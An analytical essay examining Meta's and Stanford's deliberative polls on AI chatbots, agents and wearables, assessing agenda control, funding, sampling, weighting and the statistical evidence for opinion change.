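# The debate over company-sponsored deliberative polls on AI policy

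## What the company-sponsored polls are and what is disputed

A Deliberative Poll is a survey in which a sample of the public answers the same questions twice, before and after reading about an issue, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. Governments and civil society organisations have used the method for decades. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using it to ask people how its products should behave, in events it calls Community Forums. In November 2025 five other companies joined Meta in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user.

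Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplies the method and publishes the results. James Fishkin, its director, invented Deliberative Polling. Alice Siu, its associate director, leads the Industry-Wide Forum and has publicly argued that companies should consult people this way. The dispute is over whether the polls show what an informed public wants and whether they give that public any say.

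### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 to fix a weakness of ordinary polling. Most people have little reason to study a public question, because one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. Social scientists call this rational ignorance. A conventional poll therefore picks up little more than "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. A Deliberative Poll questions a sample of people, gives them the time and information that the rest of the public lacks, and then questions them again.

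*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of the 2023 forum on AI chatbots. The polling firm YouGov gave a first survey to about 16,300 people in four countries and asked who would join a weekend of online discussion. The organisers invited some of those willing to take part and put others in a control group, which answered both surveys but did not deliberate. This let them separate the effect of the event from other influences on opinion that month. In total, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 people in the control group completed the surveys.

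Participants then received briefing materials that an advisory committee had vetted. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. A reporter for Democracy Technologies, an online publication that observed the event, describes a 50-page pack covering the forum's purpose, the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion.

The discussions took place by video in groups of about ten, with no human moderator. Stanford's software managed the queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had said nothing and moved the group from one proposal to the next. One group discussed a proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romance. The first speaker had no objection and brought up the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy, but then said it might do less harm than prostitution. Many speakers did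 not realise that they could end their turns early, so the groups sat through stretches of silence. A few participants kept their cameras off and never spoke.

Towards the end of a discussion, each group voted on questions for the experts, and a panel of six answered the chosen ones. The two sessions, one on each day, lasted about three hours each. The final survey then repeated the questions from the first survey.

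The 2025 forum on AI wearables, mainly smart glasses, is an example of the results these polls produce. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports American participants' views on glasses that continuously process the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to record. Opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support hardly changed, from 18.2% to 16.0%, while the share with no answer fell from 13.3% to 3.9% and the share in the middle roughly halved. So, on balance, the new opponents came mostly from people who had held no clear view, as one would expect if rational ignorance had been the problem.

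A poll can work even if participants' opinions do not change. Chang and colleagues stress that an opinion someone keeps after hearing the counterarguments is also a considered judgment, meaning one held after learning about an issue and weighing both sides. Participants also do not have to agree with each other, since each fills in a separate questionnaire.

Fishkin claims that the final survey shows what the whole public would think if it could consider the matter under good conditions. That inference requires that the sample resemble the public and that the conditions were in fact good. If either requirement isn't met, the survey still accurately records what the participants thought after a particular weekend, but it is much weaker evidence of what everyone else would have thought.

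### The forums so far

Five of the six forums Meta lists used Stanford's Deliberative Polling method. The exception was the earliest, a pilot on climate misinformation. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, ran it as three online citizens' assemblies, in which participants work towards a shared recommendation.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | Question |
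|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 | What should Meta do about misleading climate content that fact-checkers cannot debunk? |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual-reality spaces) | 32 countries | 6,488 | How far are platform owners responsible for protecting people there? |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
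| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should agents personalise what they do, and how should they and users interact? |
| November 2025 | AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | India, US | 503 | How should people use agents, and where do they see most value? |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | India, US | 580 | How do expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should set the rules? |

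The participant numbers come from Meta, except those for the wearables forum, for which Meta gives a rounded 550 while Stanford's detailed reports count 319 people in the United States and 261 in India. Stanford's announcements of the earlier forums are less precise than Meta's list. For example, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the 2024 total as roughly 1,000.

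The Industry-Wide Forum differs from the other polls in its sponsors. Meta took part alongside Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, the delivery company DoorDash and Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, openly lists what the companies hoped to gain: products that better fit the market, trust and legitimacy with users, and closer relations across the industry that might lead to common standards. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

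Siu announced a successor in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum with more companies and a wider agenda. It is unclear whether it has taken place, and no results were publicly available by early December 2026. A seminar notice on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology* page describes a 2026 forum as "recently completed", but the paper it links to is the news item about the November 2025 event, so the date is probably a mistake.

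### Siu's argument

*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu 2025) appeared two months before the Industry-Wide Forum met. It begins with press reports about Meta's internal guidelines for its AI, which Siu treats as typical of an industry where a few people write the rules in private. She argues that competition, blind spots inside the company and the speed of development lead even well-meaning staff to give users' preferences lower priority. She expects people from varied backgrounds, given time and information, to raise questions that an internal team would miss. Citing her experience of organising Deliberative Polls around the world, she adds that deliberation leaves participants better informed and better able to weigh trade-offs.

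The forums' own data only partly support the point about learning. Among the Americans at the wearables forum, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab itself concludes that participants gained more on definitions than on how AI works. That may be enough for deciding when glasses should record, but it is less reassuring for proposals that depend on how the technology works.

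Siu recommends that companies make public input a regular part of product development and that policymakers create frameworks to encourage it. She also concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". This concession is larger than it looks, because every forum in the table is a voluntary experiment. The essay does not say what should replace them. Siu does not propose that the law require consultation or that companies be bound by the results. Most of what she describes is input to decisions that companies would still make themselves, which is less than the essay's title suggests.

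The essay also uses Meta awkwardly, first as its opening example of closed-door rule-making and then as its first example of the cure. By September 2025 the company had already held two forums on chatbots and agents, with 2,432 participants in nine countries by its own count (Siu's figures of 1,500 and six are too low). Siu does not discuss whether or how those forums affected the internal guidelines. This does not refute her argument that companies deciding alone will miss things, but it does suggest that a company can hold a forum without opening up its rules.

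### Company rules and public law

In this debate, "AI policy" can mean either a company's product rules or public law. A product rule is a company's decision about its own service, such as whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations. Meta can adopt such a rule and drop it a month later, and the rule doesn't bind Microsoft. Public law applies to every company in a jurisdiction, courts and regulators enforce it, and the legislators who pass it are accountable to voters.

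Most of what the forums discuss is of the first kind. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* describes a metaverse agenda of 56 proposals that Meta or another platform owner could carry out. For comparison, the lab has also polled people on legislation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes its October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. A national sample of 202 people and a Colorado sample of 52 discussed AI in work, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the firms that build and use it.

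The wearables forum also took up public policy by asking who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. Participants rated each possible decision-maker separately. After deliberation, 38.9% of the Americans supported leaving the decision to governments, 23.9% to companies and 67.9% to individuals. In the Indian report, support was 74.1% for governments, 53.3% for companies and 71.4% for individuals (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Meta can do little with the Indian preference for government rules beyond complying with any that are passed. Legislators could do more with it, and Siu evidently has them in mind when she calls the findings essential for policymakers as well as for technology companies in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

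A poll used to argue for legislation should meet a higher standard than one used to design a product. A company that asks people how its glasses ought to work is doing careful market research. It needs no democratic mandate for that, and if the sample is poor, much of the harm falls on the company. When the same percentages are presented in a debate about legislation as the views of the American or Indian public, they affect people who will never buy the glasses but may well be filmed by them. The distinction is less clear for a company as large as Meta, whose product rules reach billions of people. The lab itself described the metaverse questions as "the beginnings of a social contract", which suggests a purpose beyond market research.

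### Evidence, fairness and influence

To ask whether these polls can legitimately inform AI policy is to ask three things at once.

One dispute is about whether the results are good evidence of informed opinion. This depends on who took part, what they read and how the questions were worded. The results could be good evidence even if the sponsor chose every topic to suit itself. For example, people's answers about chatbot memory could be sound even if nobody asked them about the electricity that chatbots use.

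That omission would matter a good deal to whether the procedure is fair. Fairness depends on balanced materials and each participant's chance to speak, but also on agenda control, the power to decide which questions and possible answers participants consider. Participants can get equal turns to speak even if the sponsor has already limited what they can discuss.

Another question is whether the results affect what anyone decides. A company may ignore an excellent poll or act on a bad one. When Meta launched the programme, Harris (2022) called the participants' recommendations "non-binding" in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* and promised to publish the results with a response. Democracy Technologies reported that the 2023 forum began with no agreement on follow-up. According to the same article, governments ignore citizens' recommendations too. Voters, however, can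 punish a government for doing so.

Participants' ratings cannot settle these questions. After the metaverse forum, more than 80% called the issue guide balanced, which is some evidence of fairness, at least from the participants' perspective. They were also largely confident (79%) that Meta would take the results seriously, but this measures their trust in Meta before it had responded.

Much of the recent criticism is about AI governance in general, not these forums. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, wants any system of AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. A poll sponsored by a technology company does not meet Landemore's requirement of independence, however good its sample is. Fishkin's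 defence, that the poll shows what people would think under good conditions, does not address her objection, which is about who is in charge.

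## Who chooses the questions and writes the materials

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 chatbot forum, and Chang and colleagues describe them as countries with many Meta users. That is a sensible basis for product research but an odd one for finding out what "the public" thinks about AI. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's generative AI team and its governance team set the topics together with Stanford. Meta therefore shared control of the agenda, but two of the three teams worked for the company whose products the participants were discussing.

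Under Meta's published criteria, a topic should be significant, be difficult (posing real trade-offs or dividing opinion), and affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". These criteria leave the company wide discretion over which topics to choose. The 2023 agenda did not include whether a chatbot should have to pass an outside safety test before release, or who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice, though both questions would meet all three criteria.

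For the Industry-Wide Forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that the public would discuss "complex questions the AI industry is considering", so the agenda apparently started from the companies' list of open problems. It is also unclear who made the final decisions. Stanford says that it convened the companies, while Meta writes in its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* that "we conducted" the event, though this may just be loose wording.

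The Behavioural Insights Team says it created the participants' educational materials in 2023. Chang and colleagues describe the forum's design and say who vetted the materials, but they don't say who drafted the individual proposals.

### Vetting and the expert panels

The advisory committee that vetted the 2023 materials also supplied many of the experts. Chang and colleagues call the committee "distinguished" in their account of the design but do not name its members. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab does the same in its report on the American wearables participants, so readers of that report can't check whether the committee included anyone inclined to object.

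The Industry-Wide Forum did better on this point. Its reviewers checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some later sat on the expert panels. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists among the reviewers the Collective Intelligence Project (a non-profit that gathers public input on AI), the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group), and academics from two Indian institutions, Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology in Jodhpur.

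One of these reviewers, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also a partner in the project. It announces in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it has joined Stanford and the six companies in convening the public, and that it developed a round of its own Global Dialogues "in close partnership" with the forum. A partner can still catch a slanted paragraph in a briefing pack, but its approval is weaker evidence of balance than an outsider's would be. Checking a pack for balance is also a different job from choosing the proposals in it, and Stanford does not say whether the reviewers could add or remove any.

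In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin defends the 2023 forum on the grounds that participants weighed the pros and cons of each proposal and put their questions to "panels of competing experts". Meta calls the panellists "industry experts" and says their job was to correct misinformation and raise new trade-offs. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people in the industry disagree with each other. But they probably disagree over a narrower range than a panel that included, say, a consumer lawyer and a trade unionist.

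The participants' right to write the questions is a safeguard because it lets them raise subjects the organisers didn't plan. For example, a group could ask who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes, and the answer might change how people rated the proposals. But the group could not add a proposal to the final survey.

At the wearables forum, participants could also consult a Stanford chatbot beforehand, and 56.5% of the Americans and 85.2% of the Indians did. Stanford gave it only the briefing materials and set it to decline unrelated questions. This lowers the risk of invented answers, but anything left out of the briefing was also missing from the chatbot. After the event, over 90% of the Americans agreed that the discussion platform had given everyone a chance to take part, while 20% agreed that it had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, a large enough share to be worth following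 up.

### Who pays

The Behavioural Insights Team describes the 2023 forum as "sponsored by Meta", which is the plainest published statement about money. Stanford prefers the word "collaboration". In its report on the American wearables participants and its announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum's results, the lab does not say how much the companies paid, what the money covered or whether the sponsors could approve the questions. Stanford publishes the final reports itself, which makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress an unwelcome result, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the contracts whether the lab has a guaranteed right to publish.

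Missing terms are not evidence of interference, but a company can affect academics' independence without changing their findings. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the independent observer of an earlier project in which Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election. He judged the studies rigorous but found that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. The project did not involve deliberation, so it is only a partial comparison.

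### What the 2023 forum asked

Chang and colleagues report 38 proposals, but their comparison of participants with the control group covers 36 rated items. All 36 concern how chatbots behave or how people may use them: which sources a chatbot cites, what data it draws on, whether it may offend, how human it seems, and whether it may act as a romantic partner. None covers whether a company should release a chatbot at all, who is liable for harm, or how governments should regulate, and none mentions children. Only one mentions the law, a proposal that users be free to interact with chatbots as they wish "within legal bounds", and it takes the existing law as given.

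Chang and colleagues report that participants raised job displacement as a risk, but no poll question covered it, so there is no percentage showing how many shared that concern.

The narrow agenda has a reasonable defence. Meta can change how its chatbot behaves but cannot rewrite liability law, so it asked about what it controls. Two sessions of about three hours also allow at most ten minutes per item, even before subtracting the expert panels, so any new subject would have displaced an old one. This justifies a short list, but it doesn't explain why so many items were variations on one theme.

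### "Acceptable if informed"

That theme is disclosure. Judging by their wording, 15 of the 36 items concern whether someone knows what the chatbot is doing or has given permission. Several features appear in two versions, and the table gives the share of Americans in favour of each version after deliberation.

| Feature | Version without disclosure or permission | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
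| Chatbot as humanlike as possible | 18.7% | 51.7% |
| Chatbot uses past conversations | 34.0% | 74.5% |
| Chatbot uses online activity | 43.4% (permission not mentioned) | 70.6% |
| Chatbot helps the user in relationships with other people | 25.9% | 52.1% |

Chang and colleagues conclude from responses to the items about humanlike chatbots that participants did not object to such chatbots as long as the user was informed. Siu considers it a recurring theme of the forums that properly informed people are open to uses of AI.

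After deliberation, the average American rating on the humanlike items fell from 3.30 to 2.76 out of 10 for the version in which users are not told, and rose slightly from 5.56 to 5.66 for the version in which they are. The gap between the two versions was already 2.26 points before anyone deliberated, and it grew to 2.90. Most of the final gap therefore came from the options themselves, not from the briefing materials or the discussions.

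The forum also asked, with no condition attached, whether chatbots should be humanlike. After deliberation, 43.4% of the Americans leaned towards yes and 39.0% towards no. Support was about 8 points higher than that 43.4% with disclosure and about 25 points lower without it. The question formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the contrast comes mainly from a dislike of concealment. Because few people will defend deceiving users, a proposal to deceive them makes the honest version beside it look like a moderate compromise, even though opinion on humanlike chatbots was split.

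The wording does not seem to have dictated the answers. In all four countries, more participants opposed than supported letting informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships (42.6% to 36.6% in the United States), so disclosure evidently did not make every use acceptable. Over 70% in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship.

However, responses on the same topic also show how much the phrasing mattered. The proposal to let users interact with chatbots in any lawful way, *regardless* of whether they are informed, was more popular than the romance proposal in every country. In Brazil the figures were 63.7% and 37.7%. Yet the more popular proposal also permits lawful romance, without requiring that users be informed. This inconsistency remained after a weekend of deliberation. People may have reacted to the word "romantic" or found "within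 legal bounds" reassuring.

Rating each proposal separately also lets people support ones that are in tension. Among the Americans, 70.6% favoured personalisation based on online activity with the user's permission, and 64.6% wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that don't rely on user data, so at least 35% must have supported both. Chang and colleagues plausibly infer that participants wanted personalisation to be available but not the default, though a product manager and a privacy campaigner could still each cite a majority from the same results.

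It is also unclear what "informed" requires. Among the Americans, 39% said a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot once, at registration, 37% said periodically and 19% said with every response. A single notice, the most popular choice, would cost a company little, and certainly less than giving up the feature. American support for the use of past conversations rose from 74.5% to 78.0% under the strictest condition offered, that users could also see and delete their chat history. No item offered an independent audit or an age limit, so the forum didn't test whether people would have preferred those. The results are good evidence that people object to concealment, but much weaker evidence that disclosure is all they want.

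### Who should make the rules for AI glasses

The 2025 wearables forum went further and included questions about who should set the rules. These survey items were narrower than the guiding question in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" They were all about who should decide how *people can use* AI glasses in public, at work or school, or in private. None covered who should decide what Meta may collect through the glasses or how long it may keep the footage.

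Within those limits, participants distinguished between private settings and workplaces or schools. Among the Americans, support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and 83.5% wanted individuals to decide in private settings. The Indian participants favored a larger role for government. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's Indian results, 70.5% supported government decisions about use at work or school, compared with 36.0% of the Americans. For private settings, the figures were 47.3% and 15.2%.

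American support for having no rules about use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, although most participants wanted people to decide for themselves "based on social norms and expectations". They may have wanted personal choice within some basic legal limits, a combination that no item offered. Stanford reports that many participants, when discussing private settings, called on companies and governments to provide basic privacy protections, particularly on consent to recording. Meta's summary reports the Americans' preference for "individual agency" but omits their growing opposition to having no rules.

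Stanford's tables use the label "if beneficial to you" for another set of items, on sharing personal data for AI research. A sceptic would want much of the discussion to be about whether the person sharing the data would in fact benefit.

### An agenda taken from a statute

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act covered consumer rights and companies' legal duties. Deliberative Polling can therefore address questions of liability, and the absence of these subjects in 2023 was a choice about the agenda.

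Elected legislators had written the proposals and had to defend them in public, whereas nobody at Meta has to explain to voters why an item did or did not make the list. Birkeland (2026) reported in *AI policy group makes recommendations* on a policy group's advice about implementing the law. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law, responded that it should have teeth and that consumers should be able to correct the information behind a decision.

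A statute also restricts the agenda, and following Colorado's Act left generative AI out of the discussion. Stanford's page about the poll lists no funder, so it is unclear who paid for it. The poll can therefore be compared with Meta's forums on where the questions came from, but not on funding.

Canning Malkin, an independent researcher, told Democracy Technologies that governments, too, are rarely neutral parties in these exercises, and that "a ceiling has been set" before anyone selects the experts and participants. The outlet's reporter adds that private firms' involvement complicates the problem further. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

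### Objections to any sponsored agenda

A better list of questions would not satisfy everyone. Böker argues in *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* that mini-publics (small groups chosen to resemble the population and brought together to deliberate) tend to serve the authorities they advise. The argument is about government and covers deliberative polls in general, but it does not address company forums.

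Böker begins from the premise that people are moral equals, so nobody's authority over others is justified by default. Those in power owe reasons to the people subject to them, and no justification is ever final, because citizens can always demand another. Legitimacy therefore depends on citizens actively challenging authority. An organiser can design an event to inform people or to produce usable advice, but cannot design it to make them critical. Böker accepts that some mini-publics have been highly critical, but denies that their design made them so. Böker's worry is that a well-run event takes the place of the challenge that legitimacy requires.

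For Meta, this would mean that even a forum with a perfect agenda could not settle whether the company's rules are legitimate. The analogy is imperfect, since a user can leave Facebook more easily than a country, although a passer-by being filmed by someone's glasses cannot leave in the same way. Böker's standard is also so demanding that no single procedure could meet it, so failing it does not make a company poll worse than other procedures. The failure is still a reason not to present a forum's results as the public's consent, but it does not affect the narrower claim that the results are evidence of informed opinion.

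Landemore and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also call for independence, but for a different reason, in a September 2026 essay on the pace of frontier AI development. They argue that laboratories and governments would each prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they can't trust their rivals to hold back. The rivals lack assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival when the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. They therefore propose an independent assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

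The same reasoning applies to the forums. Participants may answer sincerely when they rate options that a company helped define, and their answers may be useful to the company, but those answers won't reassure people who distrust it. An independent assembly would still need someone to fund it, draft its questions and choose its experts, and few people do this work. Tang is also a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, which vetted the materials for the Industry-Wide Forum.

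## Who takes part and what the surveys measure

Defenders of Deliberative Polling usually cite random sampling as evidence that a poll's participants resemble the public. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the method as starting with a "random, representative sample of citizens". Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses Fishkin's lab, calls the 2023 chatbot forum's participants "scientific samples" on its *Science and Technology* page.

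In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of selection, so pollsters can calculate how far the results are likely to be from the population's views. YouGov recruited the 2023 participants from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. Nobody knows how likely a given adult is to join one. For the lab's 2021 poll on climate and energy, the research organisation NORC used a stricter method, drawing both the participants and the control group from a panel built by random selection.

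Chang and colleagues give the numbers at each stage of recruitment in 2023:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
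| Completed the control surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

About a third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited took part. Fewer than one in ten of the original respondents ended up deliberating. People who work weekends, dislike video calls or have no interest in AI were presumably more likely to drop out. A random sample would have had the same problem at these stages, since few people will give up a weekend for a poll, but it would have started from the whole population.

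### What weighting can repair

YouGov weighted the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population on age, gender and education, plus race in the United States. It adjusted the weights for one trait at a time and repeated the process until the sample matched on all of them.

In the Brazilian sample, only 7.7% of participants, or 26 people, had no more than a primary education. In the comparison with the control group, this category makes up 21.7% of participants, so YouGov apparently weighted the 26 people's answers to count almost three times each on average. Weighting corrects the group's share, but the views of 26 people still represent those of a large part of Brazil.

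The equivalent groups elsewhere were even smaller. The published percentages imply 11 such participants in the United States and four in Spain. Chang and colleagues report that the least educated Spaniards were 30 to 40 points less supportive of predictable chatbots than other Spaniards, but a gap based on four people is almost no evidence about Spain.

Weighting also cannot correct for traits that YouGov left out of the weights, such as experience with AI. Before the event, 59.5% of American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. These users were 20 to 30 points more supportive than non-users of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If only 30% of American adults had used a chatbot at the time, weighting the sample to match that share would have lowered initial support for the proposal by 6 to 9 points, even if the sample already matched the population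 on age, gender, race and education.

Chang and colleagues write that these are "weighted results, and therefore, the results are generalizable" to each country's population. That doesn't follow from weighting alone, because weighting can't establish that participants think about chatbots much as non-participants of the same age, gender and education do. This may be roughly true for some proposals.

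### The case for the samples

The best defence of the 2023 samples is to compare them with an open consultation, which a company would otherwise have used. Anyone can answer an open consultation, so it mostly attracts people who already care about the subject, and a campaign group can flood it. YouGov approached people who had signed up for surveys in general, and about 40% of those who took part had never used a chatbot. An open consultation on chatbots would probably have missed most of these non-users.

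The participants and the control group also matched closely on gender and mostly on age, but less closely on education in Brazil and Spain. Some of this similarity arises because YouGov weighted both groups towards the same population targets. The similarity of their opinions is more informative, since YouGov did not weight on opinions. Before the event, the two groups differed significantly on three of the 36 rated items in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences per country.

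Germany was the exception, with significant differences on 13 of the 36. The German participants were more opposed than the control group to chatbots using people's online activity (4.04 against 4.98 on a scale from 0 to 10) and more favourable to globally recognised sources such as the World Health Organization (7.71 against 7.14). The largest gap, 1.1 points, was on letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots. Chang and colleagues reply that the gaps were small and that both groups were on the same side of the scale each time. That is true, but the German groups differed even though they were within a percentage point of each other on gender and had similar age profiles. Weighting a sample to match on such traits can therefore still leave differences of opinion about chatbots.

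Even the good matches in the other three countries are weaker evidence of representativeness than they seem. Everyone in the control group had also expressed interest in the event, so the comparison shows that one set of volunteers resembled another. Chang and colleagues do not report a comparison between the participants and the 10,868 people who answered YouGov's first survey but did not express interest, which would be a better test.

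The Collective Intelligence Project is more cautious about its own work, describing a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries as "not a nationally representative opinion poll". Meta's forum had far more people per country and a much better claim to being nationally representative, but a similar caveat would have been appropriate.

### The samples since 2023

Stanford's public accounts give less detail about how it recruited the later samples. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (April 2025) covers the 2024 forum on AI agents, which had a control group of 1,033, but its summary does not name a recruiter. CDDRL's research brief, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, does not name one either. It describes the participants as representative of the general population in five countries, but its methods section describes the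 sample only as representative "with respect to gender".

The 2024 discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which excluded, for example, Indians who speak only Tamil or Bengali. It is also somewhat unclear which population the sample was meant to represent. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the event as seeking feedback from "Meta's users", who differ from the general public, especially in countries where many people are offline.

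The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced "nationally representative samples" of the United States and India for the Industry-Wide Forum without explaining how it found the participants. It also calls the Americans at the wearables forum representative. Its report on that forum gives their age, gender, education and type of area, but not the recruitment method or the size of the control group. The samples may well be as good as those of 2023, or better, but readers have less information to judge them by.

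### Separating the event from everything else

People follow the news between the two surveys, and answering the first one may prompt them to think about the subject. To allow for this, Stanford uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change.

One of the 2023 proposals was that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the user's experience, even if the user is not informed. On the scale from 0 to 10, the American figures were:

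- Participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15, a change of −0.965 before rounding.
- The control group fell from 5.14 to 4.77, a change of −0.368.
- The difference between the two changes is about −0.6, which Chang and colleagues report as −0.595.

The fall among people who did not deliberate was therefore more than a third as large as the fall among participants. The remaining 0.6 points of the participants' fall are the estimated effect of the event, which is statistically significant. The proposal also produced the largest effect in Brazil (−1.148) and a significant one in Spain (−0.491). In Germany, the fall was 0.91 points among participants and 0.45 in the control group, and the difference was not significant. Without a control group, the whole German fall would have looked like an effect of deliberation.

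The method assumes that, without the event, the participants' opinions would have changed as the control group's did. This is plausible but not guaranteed. Chang and colleagues do not say whether YouGov assigned people to the two groups at random. Even if it did, the people who gave up a weekend to deliberate may already have been more willing to reconsider their views than those in the control group. Forty-one percent of the Americans invited to deliberate took part, while 61% of those in the control group completed their surveys, which took much less effort.

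A significant result can also come mainly from a change in the control group. In Germany, the estimated effect on support for secretly using AI in one's relationships with other people was +0.451, even though participants' support fell by 0.12 points, because the control group's support fell by 0.565. Deliberation may have protected participants from some influence that affected everyone else that month, but noise in the control group's answers is at least as likely an explanation.

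In its 2025 wearables report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares the American participants with the control group before the event, when the two groups differed significantly on two proposals. It gives none of the control group's later answers, so the large rise in opposition to glasses that automatically decide when to record is only a before-and-after change among participants. The rise is probably too large to be mostly drift, but the report does not show how much of it was.

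### How many opinions changed

Of the 36 items in 2023, the estimated effect of the event was significant at the 5% level for seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, each country would still have 1.8 significant results on average (0.05 × 36).

The counts of significant results for Brazil, Germany and Spain are well above what chance would produce. The American count of four is less convincing. If the items were independent, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in ten, and the true likelihood is higher because answers to similar proposals tend to move together. Two of the American results concerned past conversations, one concerned scientific and press sources, and one concerned how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. The two on past conversations are probably real, because they fit the pattern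 in other countries.

These counts could also be too low. The control group had about 240 Americans, so the survey could easily miss a modest effect, and several estimated shifts of around 0.4 points were not significant. The data are consistent with many small changes in American opinion but establish few of them.

Stanford replies that an opinion which survives the opposing arguments is also a considered judgment. This is right in principle, but the surveys can't distinguish people who weighed the arguments and kept their opinion from people who ignored them, since both give the same answer before and after deliberating.

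The knowledge questions offer some indirect evidence, as mixed as the evidence from the wearables forum. After the 2023 event, 49.6% of the Americans knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, up from 34.0% beforehand. Only 37.3% could identify an accurate description of how chatbots work, up from 29.5%, although the briefing materials contained the answer.

If deliberation changes few answers, an ordinary survey would have given the sponsors almost the same percentages at much lower cost. Defenders of the polls can fairly respond that nobody knows this in advance, and that a company learns something when a preference proves firm.

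### The rise in positive views of AI

The 2023 survey also included a question about AI's effect on people's lives. The share of Americans who saw a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. It also rose in the other three countries, most of all in Spain (from 65.8% to 74.6%). Chang and colleagues list this among their main findings but give no control comparison for it; their control-group tables cover only the rated proposals. The American rise of 4.6 points could therefore be due to the event, a change in the national mood, or both.

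The later forums make chance alone an unlikely explanation for the rise in positive views. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists results for ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, and positive views rose in all ten, by amounts ranging from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the 2025 American sample, the share with positive views rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. The lab reports that the American share after deliberation fell by 9.7 points between 2023 and 2025, but its own figures, 54.4% and 47.2%, differ by 7.2 points. The table again has no control figures.

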